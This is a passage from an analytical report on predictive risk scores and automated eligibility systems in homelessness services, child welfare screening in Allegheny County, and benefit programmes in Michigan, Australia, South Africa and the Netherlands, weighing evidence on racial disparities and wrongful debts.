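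This evidence makes under-reporting plausible but does not measure it. A direct test would compare people's answers with their records to see whether Black applicants more often leave out a hospital stay or an arrest.

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT, partly because agencies weren't using the survey as OrgCode had intended. KFF Health News nevertheless reported that an estimated two-thirds of homeless agencies still used it.

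### Replacing the survey with a model

In August 2020, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which also scores reports of child abuse, stopped asking homeless people about their troubles, which they may under-report. Its Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) instead uses three predictive risk models that draw on county records of health, jail, courts, child welfare and earlier homelessness. The models estimate a person's chances, within a year, of going to jail, of entering hospital for a mental health or addiction problem, and of visiting an emergency room at least four times. The software, which does not use race as an input, combines the results into a risk score from 1 to 10.

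In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change. They counted people as served once they had enrolled with a housing provider, even if they had not yet moved in.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before the change (1 to 16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
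| Average AHA score after the change (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Served after the change, among those who also took a backup survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |

Before the change, Black and white people with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to be served, so staff seemed to be treating them alike. But when Cheng and colleagues calculated the AHA scores that the same people would have had, they found that among those at highest risk by that measure, providers had served white people more often.

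The new model removed the white advantage in scores, and staff followed it, since high scorers became more likely to get services. But the overall gap in services did not measurably shrink. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the backup survey, a shortened VI-SPDAT that staff use when the county has too few records on someone. The higher of the two scores counts, so the backup can only raise a client's score. White clients were twice as likely to take it, mainly because more of them had lived outside the county or had used few of its services. Excluding clients who took it, the figures imply that providers served about 21 percent of white clients and 20 percent of Black clients.

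In Los Angeles, having more agency records could move someone up the queue for housing, and people with few records needed the backup survey to compete. Eubanks, by contrast, argues that poor people suffer because agencies hold so many records on them.

The other reason is that White clients were more often disabled or chronically homeless, which makes people eligible for some housing programmes whatever their score. Once Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the racial gap among people who took the backup survey was no longer statistically significant, mostly because the estimate had become less precise, as only 399 people had taken the survey.

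The main result has a similar weakness. The estimates for high-risk Black clients leaned towards a narrowing gap, but they were too uncertain to distinguish from no change, and the pandemic altered housing rules at about the same time. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the study's four authors, led the development of the AHA. Her role would be a reason to distrust a very positive result, but this result was disappointing for the tool.

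### What Los Angeles uses now

After The Markup's investigation, the Los Angeles city council voted unanimously to demand a reform plan. According to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024), LAHSA missed the April 2023 deadline but gave the score less weight. The highest scorers had previously come first, but by early 2024 staff could prioritise anyone with 8 points or more, depending on other factors, and people no longer needed a score to enter temporary housing.

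The city's new survey, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool or LA HAT, came out of the USC study and has 19 questions. Some now include a promise that answering yes "will not result in punishment". The researchers advised staff to build some trust before asking the questions, and to ask them in private. Los Angeles County's *Black People Experiencing Homelessness (BPEH) Recommendation Tracker* (2025) describes a plan to train more than 1,000 staff between December 2024 and July 2025. By April 2026 the new survey had replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults, according to Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026). Families and young people would stay on the older tools, according to the 2025 tracker, although The Markup had found even wider racial gaps among people under 25.

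USC had to give up some accuracy for fairness. Its most accurate version ranked people correctly 64 percent of the time. Adjustments that cut the gap between Black and white people from 5.9 points to 0.7 lowered that figure to 60 percent. The published scoring also reverses the problem Eubanks saw with jail. Spending more than 24 hours in police detention in the past six months adds five points, more than any other answer. This makes sense if detention predicts later danger, but it also means that heavier policing of Black people raises their scores, which may partly explain why the gap narrowed.

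The researchers produced these figures by rescoring answers to the old questions, so the figures cannot measure how well the LA HAT works now that staff ask different questions in a different way. LAHSA was due to finish a review of the tool's first six months in September 2025, but no public evaluation of the tool in use appears to exist yet.

Los Angeles could also choose tenants without a score. KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing* reported that under the mayor's new system, the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles was uneasy about council offices handpicking tenants for supportive housing. The foundation objected that politicians would respond to constituents' complaints rather than to need. There may also be less housing to allocate by any method, because on 11 June 2026 the federal housing department announced that it would immediately suspend all its funding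 to LAHSA and the wider network of homeless services in Los Angeles.

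## Did Allegheny County's child welfare score widen racial disparities?

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016 to help hotline staff choose which reports about children to investigate. Black people make up 13.5 percent of the county's 1.2 million residents, but about half of the reports involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Before the tool was introduced, staff were already investigating a larger share of reports about Black children than of reports about white children. The dispute is over whether the tool widened that gap.

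### From a phone call to a score

Staff use the score only when the county can decide for itself whether to investigate a report, as it can for neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Such reports were 79 percent of the total in 2017. For example, a teacher might tell the hotline that a nine-year-old girl keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes, which suggests neglect. If the teacher alleged physical or sexual abuse, Pennsylvania law would require an investigation.

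The screener who takes the call looks up everyone in the household in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, mental health and addiction services, juvenile justice, the jail, benefit programmes and the largest local school districts. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people. The model uses these records, but not race, to estimate how likely a court is to order each child's removal from the home within two years if the county investigates. The software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 percent of children, and 20 marks those with the highest estimated risk.

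The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so if one child scores 9 and another scores 18, the report counts as an 18. At 18 or above, if a child under 16 lives in the home, the screen displays "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. The screener can still recommend closing the report, but a supervisor must approve. If the highest score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the report, though staff can investigate without asking anyone. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

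When the county investigates, someone who never sees the score visits the home and has 60 days to finish the investigation. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which may bring services, monitoring or, if a court agrees, foster care.

Before 2016, screeners could look up the same kinds of records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. Staff had been closing 27 percent of the highest-risk reports and investigating 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies, quotes Erin Dalton, the department's director, defending the tool on the grounds that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such choices a year "with incredibly imperfect information". But if "highest-risk" means a high score from a model, the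 two percentages show only how often staff disagreed with the model, not whether staff or the model was right.

### What the score stands for

The first version of the AFST predicted the chance that a child would be placed in foster care and the chance that someone would report the child again, and the screener saw whichever was higher. Eubanks objects in her book that neither outcome is abuse. A second report, for instance, may come from a hostile neighbour or a former partner.

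Later versions of the score no longer predict repeat reports, only removal from the home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in a 2024 research summary that a high score for repeat reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The department kept foster placement as its proxy, although on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years.

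Placement and harm are related. A 2020 study in JAMA Pediatrics by the tool's developers and several colleagues compared its scores with hospital records and found that children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries. This is good evidence that the score tracks danger on average, but it doesn't show whether a given score means the same danger for a poor family as for a rich one.

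Eubanks's complaint that poor people leave more records applies here too, since parents who pay for a private therapist or drug clinic leave no record of it in the Data Warehouse. The county responded on 31 January 2018, accusing her of numerous inaccuracies and denying that the tool targeted the poor. Eubanks (2018) replied on her website two weeks later by quoting her interview with Dalton: "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton had added that all the county's data systems were biased, but that the data could still help protect children.

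Eubanks and the county also disagreed about what the same numbers showed. By Eubanks's account, the county's response implied that using public services raised the score of 55 percent of families. She took this as confirmation, though it also means that using services lowered the score or made no difference for the other 45 percent. The county had published the list of variables but refused to give her their weights, which an outsider would need to work out how a benefit record affects a score.

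Her point is strongest when applied to how much the county knows about each family, since the Data Warehouse covers far too many people to contain only the poor. A middle-class parent may appear in it because of a child's school record, but a model can infer much more from the file of a parent who has spent ten years on benefits, in public clinics and in and out of jail.

Eubanks also warns of a feedback loop in which a high score brings closer scrutiny and any removal that follows counts as a correct prediction. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence what they notice in the home. But an investigation still makes removal more likely, because when the county closes a report without investigating, it usually doesn't contact the family again.

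Finally, Eubanks and the county disagreed about overrides. The county acknowledged that staff closed 30 percent of the reports with the highest scores, and it denied that the system triggers investigations automatically. Eubanks answered that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, which is a fair description of the default. She was less convincing when she treated the 30 percent as an error rate, because a closed report shows only that a supervisor disagreed with the model, not which of them was wrong.

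### Two kinds of gap

Suppose another county receives reports about 1,000 Black and 1,000 white children, and a model rates 400 of the Black children and 200 of the white children as high risk.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 400 | 200 | |
| Rated low risk | 600 | 800 | |
| Share of high-risk children investigated | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Share of low-risk children investigated | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
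| Share of all children investigated | 56% | 38% | 18 points |

The disparity is 18 points overall and 10 points between children with the same rating. The remaining 8 points arise because a larger share of the Black children have a high rating.

If staff start treating equal ratings equally, and investigate 75 percent of high-risk children and 35 percent of low-risk children of either race, they will investigate 51 percent of the Black children and 43 percent of the white children. The conditional disparity disappears, but an unconditional disparity of 8 percentage points remains.

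Whether those 8 points are unfair depends on whether the higher ratings reflect real danger, which poverty can cause, or only closer official scrutiny of Black parents. An evaluation can report both kinds of disparity accurately without settling that question.

### The first two years

The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool independently. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the AFST with about 34,000 reported in the 18 months after it was fully running.

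The share of Black children whom staff investigated fell from 53.1 to 50.3 percent, and the share of white children from 43.7 to 42.9 percent, so the unconditional gap narrowed from 9.4 to 7.4 points. However, investigation rates had been falling before the tool arrived, and faster for Black children. The decline then largely stopped, most noticeably for Black children. If the earlier trend had continued, the gap might have narrowed further without the tool.

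Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also measured the accuracy of investigations, counting one as accurate if the agency took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose from 39.3 to 46.4 percent for white children and hardly changed for Black children, from 47.3 to 47.5 percent. About 24 more children a month had an accurate investigation, and almost all of them were white.

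Before the tool, investigations of Black families led to action more often than investigations of white families. If hotline staff had been sending investigators to Black families on weaker grounds, one would expect those investigations to lead to action less often. Perhaps the staff weren't doing this, or perhaps investigators were themselves quicker to act against Black parents; the data fit either explanation.

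The county described the tool's effect on racial disparities more favorably than its evaluators did. In a press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), Allegheny County announced that the tool and related policy changes had reduced racial disparities. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) more specifically credited the tool with narrowing the racial gap in how often investigators opened a case. The evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, had concluded that there were "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups in the outcomes they studied.

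NCCPR (2019), a campaign group that opposes what it sees as needless removals of children, accepted that the racial gap in case openings had shrunk but objected to how it had happened. The gap shrank largely because the agency opened cases on more white families. People who think the agency was missing white children in trouble would see this as progress, while those who think it already intrudes on too many families would see it as harm distributed more fairly.

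The county made other changes when it introduced the tool. It had required a home visit for any report on a household with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. Screeners, who had mostly gathered information for supervisors, began to make recommendations themselves. The evaluation therefore can't separate the software's effect from the effects of these other changes.

### When the score was wrong

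Eubanks feared that screeners would come to defer to the score. A software fault later made it possible to check this, because for a time the system recorded zeros where a family did have a history, and some screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and examined how staff had handled 11,802 reports.

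Staff corrected many of the mistakes without knowing about the fault. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake. They could do this because they had heard the call and could open the family's records.

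Call screeners did not ignore the tool. Reports that met the threshold for mandatory investigation had a 58 percent chance of being investigated before the AFST and a 71 percent chance after it, while the total number of investigations stayed about the same.

In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similar pattern in Allegheny County. Staff there investigated Black children slightly less often than before the county adopted the score and white children slightly more often, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

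All of these screeners had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that new recruits may be less ready to overrule it. Interviews by another research team, described in the county's 2024 summary, add to that concern because some screeners felt pressure to follow the score. They did not know which records went into it or how much each one counted, and a few re-ran the software with slightly different details to find out.

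### The tool without its users

If staff often overrule the score, one can ask what would have happened had they always obeyed it. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and other universities published an answer in 2022. That April the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set, so they ran everything again. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, report these results for discretionary reports:

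| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Critics and defenders of the AFST can both cite this table. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk and no others, the racial gap would have been two and a half times as wide as it was. But the gap was slightly smaller when staff used the tool than when they worked without it. These findings don't conflict, because the first compares staff using the tool with the tool acting alone, and the second compares them with staff working without it.

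Under the hypothetical rule, the county would have investigated 58 percent of all children, well above the share that staff investigated, and investigating more children can by itself widen the racial gap. But the gap would also have been wider than under staff decisions if the county had used a much stricter rule. If it had investigated only the children above the mandatory threshold, who were 26 percent of the total, it would have investigated 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. That gap is 11.7 percentage points, compared with 7.1 points under staff decisions.

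The correction reversed an earlier finding that the tool alone was right more often than staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, staff were right more often, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think anyone can say which is more accurate. They add that screeners aren't trying to predict foster care, so it is odd to judge them on it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the exercise as purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They are right about the AFST as the county has run it. But the result matters in practice once managers limit the staff's freedom to disagree with the score, and Eubanks cited a New York Times Magazine article that said the county intended to do this.

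The tool doesn't use race, yet on its own it treats the two groups very differently. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined its design in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2023). They argue that choices that look technical, such as which agencies' records to use and where to set the threshold, are policy choices. Many of the records can never help a parent, because a past spell in jail stays in the file no matter how long ago it was.

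Giving each household its highest-scoring child's score is another such choice. The threshold for mandatory investigation should pick out the top three of the twenty groups, or 15 percent of individual children, but 26 percent of children were in reports above it. The household rule probably explains much of the difference. It also gives larger families more chances to exceed the threshold, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports about Black children tend to involve more children. The rule can therefore raise the scores of Black families even when each child's risk is the same, although it doesn't use race.

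### Ten years of reports

The longest study so far is by Rittenhouse and colleagues, published in the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management in July 2026. They used 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. To make the years comparable, they recalculated scores with a single version of the model for reports from 2013 onwards. They compared the gap between Black and white families before and after August 2016.

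| | Gap before the tool | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations, all reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigations, same score and similar reports | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigations, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| A child's removal within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The unconditional gap shrank by almost a third and the conditional gap by almost half. Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, for which the software selects an investigation by default. Before the tool, staff had closed more of these reports when the family was white. The default led them to investigate white families they would previously not have investigated.

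Across all reports, the racial gap dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly reopened, but the narrowing lasted among reports with the highest scores. The published version of the paper puts that lasting narrowing at 65 percent. An earlier draft put it at 83 percent, a figure the county repeated in its 2024 summary.

The estimate for removals is less precise, and the fall of 1.7 points is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with abuse reports as the comparison group because the county investigates all of them regardless of score.

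A narrower gap would not be an improvement if staff were missing more Black children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted false negatives, meaning reports that staff closed but that were followed by a foster placement within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports about white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of reports about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. But staff using the tool still missed Black children at more than twice the rate for white children, and also investigated Black families more.

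Among families with the highest scores, more investigations than before ended without a placement. Rittenhouse and colleagues think these families may still benefit from a visit because it can bring them services, but they have not measured whether it does. A parent who fears losing a child may not consider the visit a benefit.

Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, two of the three authors, built the AFST under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. They disclose all this, and other researchers can apply for the data.

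I would be cautious because of their interests, and also because the method has a weakness that would matter whoever had used it.

 

The calculation assumes that the racial gap would not have changed without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had found investigation rates falling faster for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues also say they know of no other change in procedure at the time, although the Stanford evaluation lists the new rule on home visits and the screeners' larger role. They adjust for the children's ages, which partly addresses this problem.

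A second Stanford evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covers a later version of the model. It compared about 20,000 children from October 2019 to March 2021 with children from before the tool. Racial differences in the immediate decisions generally narrowed. Over the following six months, some differences narrowed and others widened. The pandemic began five months into the period, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the pandemic or other policy changes. The county's 2024 summary includes a table of their results that lists only differences that narrowed.

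The before-and-after comparisons found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed by 0.7 points (Stapleton and colleagues), 2.1 points (the first Stanford evaluation) and 3.3 points (Rittenhouse and colleagues). The estimates differ partly because Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports rather than children and used data starting in 2010 rather than 2015.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

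Every study of the AFST compares one period with another, and most judge decisions by what the agency itself did next. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) avoided both problems with a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. The county's 2024 summary identifies the trial site as Larimer County.

There, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. The teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a random set of families and worked as usual on the rest. The trial covered 4,681 observations, and the teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they had it. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which do not depend on what the agency decided.

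Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose team could see the score. These teams had not investigated more families overall, or even more of the families with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through old records, so they talked more about recent changes in the family. Like Stapleton and colleagues, Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the tool were more accurate and fairer than the tool would have been alone.

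The trial provides much less evidence about race, because Black children were 4 percent of the sample, or about 190 observations split between the two groups. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often. Grimon and Mills could not detect a resulting increase in harm, though with so few children they could easily have missed one. The estimated racial gap in harm halved, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The county's summary reports the reduction as 56 percent and does not mention the uncertainty.

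Vaithianathan's team built the Colorado tool too, but Grimon and Mills registered their design in advance, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the results. A larger obstacle to applying their findings in Pittsburgh is that the Colorado teams had no default to override, while in Allegheny County the default seems to account for most of the score's effect.

### Outside the agency's records

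A screening tool can only affect what happens after someone reports a family. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report suspected abuse when the child was Black and to overlook it when the child was white. They also cite more recent work that attributes most of the racial difference in reporting to real differences in risk, which are closely tied to poverty. If the findings of the first group of studies hold in Allegheny County, every comparison of investigation rates there starts from a biased set of families.

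Biased reporting also distorts the measures used to evaluate the tool. In the first Stanford evaluation, a closed report counted as a mistake if someone reported the child again within two months. About two-thirds of the additional mistakes after the tool was introduced involved Black children. The county pointed out that this could happen even if staff had been right to close the reports, because people may report Black families more often.

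Even perfect call screening could close only part of the gap. In Michigan, according to research that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, call screeners account for at most 19 percent of the difference in foster placement between Black and white children who face the same danger at home, and the rest arises at other stages.

None of the evaluations measured how an investigation affects a family that did nothing wrong. They count each such investigation as one false positive, whether it meant a single polite visit or months of fear. Parents in discussion groups told researchers that such models widen surveillance, and the county replied in its summary that many of the concerns did not appear justified. Evidence of a smaller racial gap doesn't resolve that complaint, since surveillance can be excessive even when it is spread more equally.

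Researchers have studied disability much less than race. The model draws on records of public mental health treatment, so seeking help may raise a parent's score. Gerchick and colleagues raised this concern. In early 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the AFST discriminates against disabled parents. The department does not appear to have announced any outcome. In October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use.

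Oregon's child welfare agency dropped its own screening algorithm in 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on the racial gap in Allegheny County's scores. It switched to Structured Decision Making, a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. About two-thirds of states use a version of it. California had already abandoned plans for a predictive tool, partly because of worries about race.

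A checklist also produces a risk rating, which may be worse than a predictive model's. The county's summary describes a Californian study that compared the 7 percent of children each method rated as most at risk. In the model's group, 74.9 percent entered foster care, against 50.3 percent in the checklist's. Putnam-Hornstein led that study, which uses the same disputed proxy as the AFST. Oregon does not appear to have published any comparison of its racial gap before and after the switch.

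## Have benefit systems elsewhere failed in the same way?

The problems Eubanks found in three places do not seem to be only local. Courts or official inquiries have since condemned automated benefit checks in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa. In Michigan, Australia and South Africa, the software applied crude fixed rules that misjudged people whose money came in irregularly. Dutch and British agencies instead used predictive risk models.

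### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported, looking back as far as six years. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had deliberately given false information. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

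Some of the differences came from the software's arithmetic. Employers reported pay by the quarter and claimants by the week, so MiDAS spread each quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a carpenter earned $6,500 by the middle of February, lost the job and claimed benefits. MiDAS would show earnings of $500 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks of unemployment.

Michigan charged a penalty of four times the benefit, on top of repayment. Someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, and the state collected by taking wages and tax refunds. Indiana had also treated silence as a failure to cooperate, but people there lost a benefit, while people in Michigan ended up with a fraud record and a debt.

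Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through a federal lawsuit in 2015, and the state's auditor published critical reports the following year. The agency then reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It found that 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. The 44 percent error rate shows that involving staff was a poor safeguard, though the gap between the two rates does not measure how much they helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

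Michigan had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled that case for $20 million.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, its welfare agency ran a scheme known as Robodebt. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, so the average was often the wrong figure.

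In a hypothetical benefit scheme, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $200. One person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights, working | Last 13 fortnights, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
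| Benefit paid | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim made | $200 |
| Invented overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software would produce a debt of $5,200 for a person who had reported all their income correctly. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on unemployment benefits move in and out of casual work. Averaging could also understate what someone owed if they had hidden their income. If the same person had secretly earned the $2,000 a fortnight while claiming and nothing in the other half of the year, the real overpayment would have been $600 a fortnight, but averaging would still have shown $400.

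Staff had used averages before, but they had usually checked with employers first. Robodebt removed most of those checks, so people had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be several years old. The agency's interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily rely on them.

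The scheme lasted until a test case reached the Federal Court. The agency had told Deanna Amato that she owed about $2,750 and had taken her tax refund. When it later obtained her actual pay records, it found she owed $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

In the class action that followed, Justice Bernard Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

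### South Africa's bank checks

In South Africa, the harm came from refused applications. In May 2020 the government launched the Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment of R350 (now R370, or about US$23) for working-age adults with little or no income. It reached millions of people within months, which a paper-based system could hardly have done during a lockdown.

New rules in April 2022 moved all applications for the grant online and automated the eligibility checks. The software checked applicants against government databases and counted the money paid into their bank accounts that month. If the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. The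 income limit is now R624 a month, so a person with no earnings can fail the test if they receive R700 to pay for a relative's groceries.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, according to the High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital application process. But the same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have reduced approvals however applications were checked. A settlement in another case later raised the limit to R624.

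The number of eligible people the software wrongly refused is also uncertain. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which brought the case, cited a 2021 estimate by university researchers that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people faced false rejection. The researchers did not trace individual applicants but inferred the figure from the age of the state's unemployment records, which were one to two years out of date. The estimate also describes an earlier version of the system, because the 2022 rules dropped the requirement to be unemployed. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, in the court appeal, the two groups put the database error rate at 33 percent and the share of failed appeals at 99 percent.

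The appeal rules help explain the second figure, because they barred people from submitting new evidence. Someone wrongly listed as employed in an outdated database could appeal but could not submit proof of the error. The government conceded in the High Court that this procedure was too narrow.

Judge Leonard Twala ruled in January 2025 that the online-only rule and the automated checks were unconstitutional. He also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The two groups had argued that the barriers existed to keep spending within the Treasury's budget, which covered about 8 million people, although the government estimated that 18.3 million were eligible. If they are right, the wrongful refusals helped the state stay within that budget, so officials had little reason to correct them.

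The government appealed. In August 2026 its lawyers told the Supreme Court of Appeal that replacing automated checks with staff would cause "administrative paralysis" because the system holds about 15 million people. They said expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not apply at an office (Damons 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). By 25 November the court had still not ruled. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government was delaying a permanent basic income policy until the judgment (Damons 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

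### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the failure involved both a risk model and a harsh repayment rule. Dutch parents receive a childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost of care themselves. For years the tax authority treated a small fault, such as an unpaid contribution or a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming the whole year's benefit. A parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros could owe tens of thousands. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

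From 2013 the authority used a predictive risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2021 the Dutch news organisations Trouw and RTL Nieuws reported that a low income also raised the score. Amnesty International, which examined the model that year, found that officials who received high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score.

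Low-income parents received the largest benefits, so they also faced the largest debts when the authority reclaimed everything. Migrants also suffered when officials investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, in some cases partly because of nationality. If the authority decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused a normal repayment plan.

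In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families connected with a single agency in Eindhoven. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, then began to expose the practice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and two journalists and two members of parliament continued to pursue the matter. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

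Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000. It offered each at least €30,000. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in a discriminatory and unlawful way.

Those numbers do not measure the harm done by the risk model. Many of the parents came under suspicion through the group investigations, and the debt that followed a check ruined families. Under a lenient rule, a biased model would have put foreign parents through more paperwork. The all-or-nothing rule would still have bankrupted people if the model had been fair, but they would have been a more representative group.

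### SyRI and the Rotterdam score

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a separate Dutch system that searched for fraud across several services. Public bodies could pool 17 categories of personal data. A foundation replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, then restored the identities of people the model flagged and sent their files to the ministry. The government gave a few examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year, but kept the model secret, even from the judges who had to rule on it.

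In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains the court's reasoning. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the law allowed the use of almost any data, and people had no way to follow how their own data was used, so the court could not verify that the intrusion was necessary.

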